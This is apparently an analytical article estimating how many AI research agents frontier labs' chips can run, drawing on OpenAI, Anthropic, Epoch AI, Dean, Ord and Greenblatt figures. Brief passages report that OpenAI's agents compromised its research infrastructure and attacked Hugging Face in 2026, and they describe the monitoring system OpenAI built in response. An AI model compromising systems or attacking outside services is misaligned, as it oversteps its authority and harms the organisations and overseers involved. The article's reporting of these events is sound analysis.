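Much of the growth seems to have gone into a wider range of tasks. OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents used by type of work and found increases in every category between January and August, including technical help, monitoring training runs, and writing research and infrastructure code, which was the largest category in January. High-level planning remained a tiny share. Some teams that held sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI did not report how many agents were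 making repeated attempts at the same task, so it is unknown how much of the growth came from repeated attempts rather than a wider range of tasks.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work across the company at any given time, Scripps News reported. If all of them ran continuously, they would do the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour workdays each day. By Anthropic's measure, Claude was involved in 90% of the company's research and development and "led" 26% of it. "Led" means that Claude could take a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviewed the work. According to Infobae, none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

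#### What the numbers leave out

Running time doesn't measure how much work an agent gets done. An agent that spends eight hours on the wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that fixes a serious bug in the same time. The total can also grow without a matching increase in tokens if it includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish. Subagents that read the same code add to the total even when they repeat each other's work.

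The dollar figures use list prices, which differ from OpenAI's cost of running its own models. A switch to a more expensive model would raise the figures and a price cut would lower them, even if token use didn't change. They are for the median user and a heavy user, so dividing them by the average running time wouldn't give the cost of an agent-hour.

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its data miss some of the agents' use. As TechRadar points out, more activity also doesn't show that science is moving faster. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered many claims of faster algorithmic progress credible but found it hard to tell how large the effect was.

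### Where the elevenfold growth came from

Cheaper inference accounts for little of this growth by itself. OpenAI's reported savings for GPT-5.6 give a capacity factor between 1.25 and 1.44. If an agent-hour took as many tokens in October as in May, the chip time used by each researcher's agents still had to grow by a factor of 7.6 to 8.8. At Emberson's rate of doubling every month, the savings cover about ten to sixteen days of growth.

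Savings made elsewhere in the company could have helped too. Dean's best guess is that AI systems that help with research took 4% of a leading company's computing power, while serving customers, generating training data and monitoring took 50%. A 20% cut in the cost of all this inference would free 10% of the company's computing power from those other uses. If managers gave all of it to research agents, the agents would have 3.5 times as much chip time and could produce 4.4 times as many tokens. With a capacity factor of 1.44, they could produce 6.9 times as many, which is still well below eleven even under this very generous assumption.

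OpenAI probably couldn't have moved that much, because its customers also wanted more. In the sample analysed in OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, weekly requests per active business user to the most capable models rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to all models rose only 1.4-fold. People were therefore shifting towards the models that usually cost most to run.

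Much of the growth in agent use also came before the July savings. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The spring speed-up for GPT-5.5 can explain only a small part of this increase.

#### More chips and chips moved from other work

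OpenAI acquired more chips during this period. It said in its September report that its available computing power had grown significantly since 2025, but gave no number. If computing power grew by half between May and October, which would be fast for five months, that growth and a capacity factor of 1.44 would together multiply output by about 2.2. If the number of researchers stayed the same, their agents' share of the company's chips would still have to rise about fivefold to produce elevenfold growth.

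Such a rise is possible if the share started small. Raising the agents' share of a company's chips from 1% to 5% gives them five times as many chips, but leaves everything else with only about 4% fewer. Reallocation could therefore plausibly explain much of the growth, though OpenAI has not published the shares needed to confirm it.

An episode in August shows that the company can move chips quickly. In the week after it placed security restrictions on work with its Astra model, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, fell by 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These chips went to other training and experiments, so the episode doesn't show that research agents benefited.

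The steepest rise in agent use began around the same time. Willison describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending stayed between about $150 and $165 into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. On 20 July, OpenAI had shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Some of the chips this freed could have gone to coding agents. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in July, and researchers may have spent more because they found the new model more useful.

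#### Better models

A better model gives researchers more reasons to use agents. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents became more likely to finish longer tasks without help, so handing over those tasks became less risky. In a smaller survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have OpenAI's newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This preference reflects the value of better models more than the price of tokens, since the researchers were comparing what each option could do for them.

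Better models also increase the number of agents per request. A researcher who used to ask one agent to fix a bug can now give it a larger project, and the agent may start several subagents and run for hours. This adds running time even if the researcher makes no more requests.

Under the allocation rule, a laboratory should move chips to agents when agents become more useful, until another hour of chip time is worth the same for agents as for other uses. Cheaper inference gives it more reason to do so, because each hour produces more tokens. Adding up separate contributions from better models and moved chips would therefore be misleading, since OpenAI might not have moved the chips without the better models.

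A company can't sustain this kind of growth for long by reallocating chips. If research agents went from 1% of its chips to 5% in five months, another fivefold increase would take them to about 25%, and a third would require more chips than the company has. By then, further growth would have to come from new hardware, more efficient inference or agents that need fewer tokens for the same work.

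## Estimating how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run

Companies can count the agents they are running, but they have to estimate how many their chips could run. Published estimates range from about 100,000 to billions, partly because they count different things. Most cover all the work that a company's chips, or the world's, could do. The main exception is the computing forecast for AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own research. The forecast counts only agents working on AI research.

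The units also differ, because a "worker" usually means someone who works eight hours a day, while a copy of a model can run day and night. One copy working at human speed therefore does three workdays of work per calendar day, and one working at ten times human speed does thirty.

### Dividing tokens by workers

The 2025 estimate for GPT-5 comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025). They put OpenAI's stock at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and assumed that 44% of it, or 480,000, was running models. From the chips, they estimated that OpenAI could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. They separately estimated 20 trillion from usage, by counting 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each and adding 25% for customers who reach the model through their own software. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion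 tokens a day.

The number of workers then depends on how many tokens make up a day's work:

| Tokens per workday | Where the figure comes from | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | A person thinking at 380 words per minute for eight hours | 80 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million | The same, high end | 2.4 million |

The estimate in the first row is based on equating a GPT-5 token with a token of human thought. The other rows are better evidence, because METR had timed people on the same tasks, but they cover only software. Denain and his colleagues combined the approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

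Seven million is also about 700 times the number of people at frontier AI laboratories, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10,000, including many who aren't researchers. But the estimate of seven million covers all of OpenAI's inference, most of which served customers, and it applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do. If a job includes one essential step that the model can't do, adding copies won't complete it. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research and development.

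#### Agents that read more than they write

Tokens per workday are hard to estimate for agents because they reread so much. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes figures for agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. In each eight-hour run, an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the number written gives 38 million workers, but counting the tokens read as well gives only 640,000.

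Most of what agents read is text that has already been processed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, cached prompts account for more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Processing cached prompts takes less computation than processing new text, so it would be better to calculate the chip time for reading and writing separately, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* does for the world's newest Nvidia chips.

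Milkweed avoids the problem by converting prices into chip time. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use matched 13 hours of human work. That is roughly $6 an hour, or half the cost of renting an H100 for an hour, so one H100 could do two hours of expert work every hour. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would do about 2.9 million workdays per calendar day, close to the bottom of the range from METR's tasks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both figures depend on those tasks. Prices also include an unknown profit margin, and if it was large, an H100 could do more work than Milkweed estimates.

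### The same sum with newer figures

OpenAI has far more chips than it did when Denain and his colleagues made their estimate. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's stock in December 2025 at 1.743 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If about half were running models, in line with how the company divided its computing over the year, that would be about 870,000, or 1.8 times the earlier 480,000. With every other assumption unchanged, those chips would produce about 34 trillion tokens a day, and the median estimate would rise from 7 million workers to about 13 million.

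Only some of those would be AI researchers. Dean guessed that they would use 4% of computing power. For OpenAI, that would be about 70,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of the chips running models. On those chips, the AI researchers would produce 2.8 trillion tokens a day.

| Tokens per researcher-workday | AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 240,000 | 11 million |
| 800,000 | 3.4 million |
| 4 million, as in the running example | 690,000 |
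| 8 million | 340,000 |

Even the last row is almost four times the 90,000 workdays a day that Anthropic's 30,000 agents would supply if they ran nonstop. The companies differ, but the gap suggests the estimate may be too high. It still relies on a guess at GPT-5's size. OpenAI hasn't published the number of active parameters in its newer models, and a model with three times as many would produce about a third as many tokens. Real research agents may also need more than 8 million tokens a day.

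Another problem works in the opposite direction. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but agents with long histories depend heavily on memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li rated chips by how many agent requests they could serve at once. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its peak 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The chips could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents per unit of arithmetic as a year earlier.

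According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (iXBT, 2026), the rating is based on requests that each have 262,000 tokens of text already in the cache and add about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 is worth eight H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in arithmetic speed. When Epoch AI checked the rating by running the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change, but the number of agents calculated from the ratings would halve.

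This kind of gain is unlikely to happen every year. The article cites Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, will have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. A company has to buy the new chips to get that increase.

### Comparing chips with brains

An older method uses an estimate of how many operations a brain performs instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match a human brain, given the right software. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day come to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second, which would be enough to match roughly 100,000 brains.

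Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. The published abstract of Denain and colleagues gives the number of workers as "tens of millions", so the 500 may come from an earlier draft with a median near 50 million.

Even the factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the 100,000 brains run 24 hours a day and the 7 million workers only eight. Counted in eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

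The rest of the gap comes from how much computation each method assigns to a day's work. If 10²⁵ operations produce 19 trillion tokens, each token takes about 530 billion operations, so the 240,000 tokens that represent a person's day of thinking take 1.3 × 10¹⁷. A brain at Carlsmith's rate performs 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations in eight hours, about 230 times as many. Even at 8 million tokens a day, the model would use only a seventh as many operations as the brain.

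For work that language models can already do, the token method gives the better estimate, because the computation needed to produce a token doesn't depend on biology. The brain figure was meant for a hypothetical system that could do everything a person can. Such a system might need far more computation per workday than GPT-5 used on METR's tasks, which would make the lower count more realistic.

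### Reusing the chips that trained the model

It is also possible to estimate the number of copies without knowing how many chips a company owns. Whoever trains a large model must have had the chips to do it, and when training ends, those chips can run the model. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and running it takes 2 × N per token. If the chips work equally efficiently at both, then in the time the training took they can generate

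(6 × N × D) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D tokens

The number of parameters cancels out of the estimate. Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. Over the next 100 days, the same chips could generate 90 trillion tokens, or 0.9 trillion a day. That is enough for 3.75 million AI workers using 240,000 tokens a day each, or about 110,000 using 8 million. In practice, chips are usually less efficient at inference than at training, so the numbers would be lower.

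Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ per second. At a trillion operations per token, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. That is about 1.1 million workers in the unit used by Denain and his colleagues, because ten tokens a second around the clock is 3.6 times the number they count for a person's daily thinking. Davidson expected that a GPT-5 with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text could run as 3 million copies on its own training chips. This agrees with the formula, in which the number of copies depends only on the amount of training text.

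Estimates for AI that didn't exist yet have been far larger. In the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That figure is a total of several hundred million years of work, and the number of copies running at once would also depend on how long the training had taken. It rests on an earlier report's estimates of how much computing power such a system would need for training and running, which nobody could test.

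In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested a figure of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He assumed that cost per token would stay roughly flat as models improved, partly because GPT-4 had become cheaper for customers than GPT-3 was at its release. But prices are a poor guide to serving cost. He also assumed that humans think at 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 in eight hours. Denain and his colleagues used a figure five times as high, so the same number of tokens would count as five times as many workers under Aschenbrenner's assumption.

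Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar claim since 2024. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies running around the clock at ten times human speed would complete 30 million eight-hour workdays each day.

These estimates all assume that every available copy is working, on any kind of task. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out a problem with applying them to AI research. If a laboratory uses its training chips to run AI researchers, it has nowhere to train the next model, which is what it wanted the researchers for. It could rent more chips, and AI that earned more than its chips cost would help to pay for them, but competitors with similar AI would bid for the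 same chips. The method is therefore better for estimating how many copies a company could run for a few weeks than how many it would run for a year.

### Many copies or fast copies

The number of copies means little without their speed. Dean's comparison of large and small batches for AI 2027 shows how much both number and speed can vary on the same hardware. He assumes 1,000 chips, each of which holds 17.8 terabytes of data and reads 720 terabytes per second, and a model whose 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each.

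To run as many copies as possible, Dean put the whole model on every chip. Of the 12.8 terabytes left on each chip, he reserved 1.8 for other purposes and gave 11 to the KV caches. Each copy has 20,000 tokens in context, and its cache takes up 25 gigabytes, so a chip has room for 440 copies and the 1,000 chips have room for 440,000. To write one token for each copy, a chip has to read the parameters and all its caches, which total 16 terabytes. At 720 terabytes a second, it can do this 720 ÷ 16 = 45 times a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

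For the fast arrangement, he spread the model over groups of ten chips. Each group can read 7,200 terabytes per second. There are 100 groups, and each serves only ten copies. The parameters and ten small caches come to about 5.3 terabytes, so a group can read them about 1,350 times a second.

| | Most copies | Fastest copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
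| Tokens per second in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Data read for each token written | 36 gigabytes | 530 gigabytes |

Making each copy 30 times as fast therefore reduces total output by a factor of almost 15. Each reading of the parameters serves 440 copies in the first arrangement and ten in the second.

Dean's numbers also show that small batches cause the loss, and spreading the model over more chips does not. With b copies in a batch, each chip's share of the output is

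720 × b ÷ (5 + 0.025 × b) tokens per second

however many chips work together. If each group of ten chips served 440 copies instead of ten, the laboratory would have 44,000 copies writing 450 tokens a second, with no loss of total output. This assumes that data passes between chips without delay. In practice the delay is one of the main obstacles to fast inference, according to Epoch AI's model of inference costs. In that model, the speed at which a chip can serve a standard model grows only with the cube root of its memory bandwidth, so chips that read eight times as fast would write about twice as fast. Dean made his 1,350 tokens a second conditional on good enough connections between the chips, and it should count as an upper limit.

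A laboratory might accept lower total output in exchange for speed if a project's steps must be done in order. At 1,350 tokens a second, one copy writes in a day what each slower copy writes in a month. The slower copies together get more done when the work is thousands of unrelated bug fixes.

#### Checking the inputs

At first sight, the 25-gigabyte cache looks ten times too small. Dean's model has 250 layers and vectors of 50,000 numbers. A key and a value in every layer for each of 20,000 tokens, at half a byte per number, come to

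20,000 × 250 × 50,000 × 2 × 0.5 bytes = 250 gigabytes

Dean arrives at 25 gigabytes by multiplying by 0.1 for grouped-query attention, as he notes in a footnote. In this design, several attention heads, the parallel units that consult earlier text, share one set of keys and values, so the model stores fewer of them. The figure is therefore consistent with his other assumptions.

The figures for the chip's memory are harder to reconcile. Dean describes 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes each, which makes 8.6 terabytes rather than 17.8. If the smaller figure is right, each chip has room for about 74 copies instead of 440. Each copy would run faster, at 105 tokens a second, but total output would fall by about 60%.

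Dean also calculated the speed from the chip's memory limits alone, without accounting for the time arithmetic takes. To write 19,800 tokens per second with 10 trillion parameters, a chip has to perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. He assumed each chip had the computing power of 100 H100s, which is only about 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips calculate faster at lower precision, but even if this one were four times as fast at four-bit precision, it would have to run continuously at its theoretical maximum. At this batch size, arithmetic rather than memory could easily limit the speed.

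Twenty thousand tokens is short for an agent in 2026. With the 262,000 tokens that Epoch AI uses to rate chips, each cache would grow to 328 gigabytes, and the laboratory would have room for about 33,000 copies instead of 440,000. Better model design could offset much of this growth. Dean's cache takes 1.25 megabytes per token of earlier text, while MiniMax-M2.7 rereads about a fifth as much per token and GLM-5.3-Flash a few thousandths as much. Both models are far smaller than Dean's, so they don't show how small the cache of a 10-trillion-parameter model would be.

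### The forecast for 2027

Dean used the same method to forecast how many AI researchers a leading company would run in 2027, starting from a guess at how the company would divide its computing power. The last column shows the version of the scenario in which companies keep racing.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
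| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Most of the growth goes to experiments. Dean held the share for AI researchers at 6% because he expected the company to have plenty of research labour by then but too few chips to test its ideas. A larger share would add more labour and leave even fewer chips for experiments.

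In early 2027, the company has about 7 million H100-equivalents, and 6% of them is roughly 400,000, which equals the computing power of 4,000 of Dean's inference chips. He forecast that these chips would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. He didn't say how the copies would be arranged, but groups of four chips running 300 copies each reproduce his numbers. Each group reads 2,880 terabytes per second, and its parameters and caches take up 12.5 terabytes, so it can read them all about 230 times per second, producing one token per copy each time.

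The 300,000 copies would write about 6 trillion tokens a day. That is the output of 25 million people thinking at human speed, or of 750,000 workers who each need 8 million tokens a day. For late 2027, Dean forecasts 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, with more chips and a model shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. But in his summary he gives about a million copies at 500 words per second for the end of the year, around two and a half times as much output.

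Writing 6 trillion tokens a day with a 10-trillion-parameter model, as forecast for early 2027, would take about 14 times as many operations per H100-equivalent as Denain and his colleagues assumed OpenAI was getting in 2025. Inference chips with more memory bandwidth and four-bit arithmetic could supply part of that increase. At the 2025 rate, the forecast's 300,000 copies would each write about 16 tokens per second, far below the forecast 230 but still about twice the speed of human thought by Denain and colleagues' measure.

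Dean's assumptions about the supply of chips have held up better. He expected a leading company to average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from 386,000 to 1.743 million during that year. He forecast 18 million worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that perhaps 16 million were in operation. His growth rate of 2.25 times a year may prove too low, since Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

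Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026) that Dean did much of the work on computing early and that the team essentially copied it into the scenario. He added that they could adjust those numbers a bit without changing the story very much. The count of 300,000 is therefore an input to the scenario, and the events the scenario describes are not further evidence for it.

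### Estimates for the whole world

Epoch AI returned to the question in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which starts from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need this fast memory, and its supply limits the number of chips that manufacturers can build. Li and Bye convert the shipments from 2025 to 2027 into a number of GB300 chips, then use measurements of how fast such chips serve models to estimate how many agents the chips could run.

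Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. Some of this hardware may not start work until after 2027 because data centres take time to build. The method improves greatly on the 2025 one because it uses measured serving speeds and accounts for memory from the start. The estimate covers all the world's chips and every kind of work, and Li and Bye also ask in their article's title whether there will be enough work for the agents to do.

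Other worldwide counts are much lower. Milkweed's rule of two hours of work per H100-hour gave 8 million workers for the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had in use at the end of 2024, equal to about 1% of the world's knowledge workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, estimates 6.8 million for early 2026. One of its methods divides AI companies' revenue of roughly $90 billion a year by the cost of a digital employee that writes 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day. This method measures how much AI labour customers were paying for, which can be far less than the chips could supply.

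Epoch AI's worldwide range provides a rough check on Dean's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 11% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If OpenAI still has that share when the new chips are running, and gives 6% of its computing to AI researchers as Dean expected, the researchers would have about 0.65% of the world's capacity. That is enough to run 210,000 to 1.1 million agents at once, a range that includes Dean's forecasts of 300,000 for early 2027 and 600,000 for the end of that year. This compares only the number of agents. Dean's copies write 230 to 430 tokens a second, and if Epoch AI's agents work more slowly, the same number of them would get less research done.

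## How much the estimate changes when serving gets cheaper

A 20% cut in serving cost gives a laboratory 25% more AI researchers only if nothing else in the formula changes. The full effect is

change in AI researchers = capacity factor × change in research's share of tokens ÷ change in tokens per researcher-day

where each change is a multiplier and 1 means no change. The speed of each copy matters as well, because running copies faster in smaller batches lowers the chips' total output.

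The laboratory in the running example produces 1 trillion tokens a day and uses 4 million per researcher-day, so it gets 250,000 researcher-days of work per calendar day. The table applies the 20% saving and then changes one other thing at a time.

| What else changes | Calculation | Researcher-days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250,000 × 1.25 | 312,500 |
| Each researcher-day takes 25% more tokens | 312,500 ÷ 1.25 | 250,000 |
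| Each researcher-day takes twice as many tokens | 312,500 ÷ 2 | 156,000 |
| A fifth of the tokens go to customers | 312,500 × 0.8 | 250,000 |
| Copies run 35% faster in smaller batches | 312,500 × 0.31 | 97,000 |
| Memory is full and agents spend half their time waiting | 250,000 × 1.11 | 278,000 |
| The laboratory adds monitoring that costs 20% extra | 312,500 ÷ 1.2 | 260,000 |

Small changes can together outweigh the saving. If the lab added monitoring and each researcher-day also took 25% more tokens, it would get 208,000 researcher-days, fewer than it had before serving became cheaper.

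### Tokens per researcher-day

Doubling the tokens in a researcher-day cancels three successive 20% cuts in the cost per token, since those cuts together let the same money buy 1.25³ = 1.95 times as many tokens. A laboratory could easily double its tokens by making eight attempts at each problem instead of four, or by letting each attempt run twice as long.

Better agents use fewer tokens per finished task because they waste fewer on failed attempts. The tokens per finished task equal the tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026. This halved the tokens per finished task if the tasks were comparable, which is doubtful, and if failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones. Halving is a slightly larger reduction than three successive 20% cuts.

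### The first copies of a more capable AI

The number of tokens per researcher-day could jump when a laboratory first reaches a new level of ability. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a laboratory that does this by using 100 times as much inference on each task instead of training a larger model. Its chips can then do only 1% as many tasks. In the earlier example, the chips that had trained a model on 30 trillion tokens could run between 110,000 and 3.75 million workers. A hundredfold increase in inference per task would reduce that to between 1,100 and 37,500.

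Reaching the same ability through training would increase the number of copies instead of reducing it. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as five times as much training computation, so a hundredfold increase in inference replaces about 25 times as much training. With the usual recipe, the laboratory would use five times as many parameters and five times as much text. The number of copies that the training chips can run depends only on the amount of text, so it would rise fivefold, whereas using a hundred times as much inference would cut it by a factor of 100. The training route would therefore allow 500 times as many copies as the inference route, but it would need 25 times as many chips to finish training in the same time.

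Ord also thinks the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace. AI that costs much less than human labour could earn enough to rent chips for more copies, which could earn money for still more. Expensive AI couldn't start that cycle, so safety researchers could study it and political leaders could see it demonstrated before it became cheap enough to transform society.

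The hundredfold increase is an illustration, and a laboratory wouldn't need it for every task. Ord points out that a laboratory could use 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on a hard mathematics problem and no extra on an easy one. The figure also leaves out the extra tokens that agents use only because their tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* treats those separately.

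A laboratory might also use the extra inference during training and then do without most of it once the model is trained. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program chose better moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations, and DeepMind trained the underlying model to predict the results of that search. The improved model then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days, the model without any search had a rating of 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. With search it was rated 5,185, so much of its strength still depended on extra computation. Ord considers it unclear whether the same method would improve language models very much.

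#### A few experts or many ordinary researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used costs to estimate the number of first copies in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He imagined a company with $15 million worth of computing per hour and AI that matched top human experts at ten times their cost of $300 an hour. AI can run day and night, so he counted about four hours of AI work for every hour a person works:

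$15,000,000 ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

Earlier forecasts had suggested tens or hundreds of millions.

The assumed computing budget has held up reasonably well. Greenblatt assumed that OpenAI's spending of about $570,000 an hour would triple each year for three years, which would bring it to about $15 million an hour. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million an hour, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's spending would pass $15 million an hour in the second half of 2027.

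Greenblatt's assumption that AI costs ten times as much as an expert is far less certain. Redwood Research estimates that current models cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks they complete half the time, and that this percentage hasn't risen as the models have improved. Putting 3% into Greenblatt's formula gives about 6.7 million human equivalents, 333 times as many as his assumption gives. That is a far larger change than a 20% saving could make. The lower cost doesn't disprove his assumption, though, because current models don't match top experts across all of their work.

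If the best work needed much more inference, a laboratory would have to decide how much of that work to buy. Suppose the laboratory in the running example could raise an AI researcher to top-expert level by using 100 times as many tokens. Before the saving, it could run 250,000 ordinary researchers, 2,500 experts, or a mixture such as 200,000 ordinary researchers and 500 experts. The saving would pay for another 62,500 ordinary researchers or another 625 experts.

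An expert is worth the tokens only if it achieves more than 100 ordinary researchers. That seems unlikely for routine jobs. It is more plausible when someone has to choose which expensive experiment to run, because 100 mediocre suggestions may not include a good one, and the laboratory would have to test them to find out. Greenblatt accepts that it might be best to run no expert-level copies, depending on how much each increase in inference improves ability. He also expects the same choice to arise again at a higher level of ability. By the time expert-level AI is plentiful, a laboratory may be able to run a few copies that are substantially better than any human.

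### How long the high cost lasts

The cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. Using a large collection of current and historical prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast.

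If costs fell by a factor of five to ten each year, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in two to three years, and the tenfold disadvantage Greenblatt assumes would disappear in 12 to 17 months. Greenblatt thinks the shortage of expert-level copies might last three months or less, because AI would by then be speeding up research on efficiency. For a tenfold disadvantage to disappear in three months, costs would have to fall at a rate of 10,000-fold a year. At the 50-fold annual rate he uses elsewhere in the same discussion, it would take about seven months.

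Epoch AI gives two reasons the fall in serving costs could slow. Developers achieve some of it by training small models to imitate large ones, and these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in less familiar situations. Models below a certain size also probably can't be good general-purpose agents, however well developers train them.

The fivefold to tenfold figure already includes gains from better serving software, such as speculative decoding, so multiplying it by a separate capacity factor would count those gains twice. It also includes cheaper hardware, which doesn't help a lab with a fixed stock of chips. Because the figure is based on customer prices, changes in profit margins may also account for part of it.

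Ord is mainly concerned about the newest abilities. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well, so users must pay for more tokens each time they want the benefit. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first models to manage them can be expensive. Both could be right. A laboratory that always uses its best model at high effort might see little growth in the number of AI researchers it can run, while one satisfied with last year's abilities could run several times as many.

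### Customers and monitoring

Research can lose the benefit of a saving if its share of the chips shrinks. A 20% saving would leave the number of AI researchers unchanged if that share fell from 4% to 3.2%. Customer demand may well reduce the share. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while several rough measures of demand were growing about tenfold. Some of those measures counted tokens from models of every size, so demand for the largest models could be growing more slowly. If demand does outrun supply, each token a laboratory uses for research will cost it more in lost sales.

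Safety monitoring also takes chip time. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI described its work on stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said the monitoring takes "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The system covers all inference with Astra, as well as training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity token by token and refer suspicious cases to more capable AI agents, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*.

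If a laboratory introduced this monitoring for all its AI researchers at the same time as a 20% saving, the combined factor would be

1.25 ÷ 1.2 = 1.04

and it would have only 4% more researchers. If it monitored half of their inference, the factor would be 1.25 ÷ 1.1, or 1.14. The 20% is an addition to the inference being monitored, and Xataka stresses that it is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips. Taking a fifth of the chips would cancel the saving completely. The actual overhead also varies considerably with the work.

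Introducing monitoring reduces the gain from cheaper serving only once. If the laboratory was already monitoring its researchers before the saving, or if another saving comes later, the number of researchers rises by the full 25%, provided the overhead stays at 20%.

### Speed and memory

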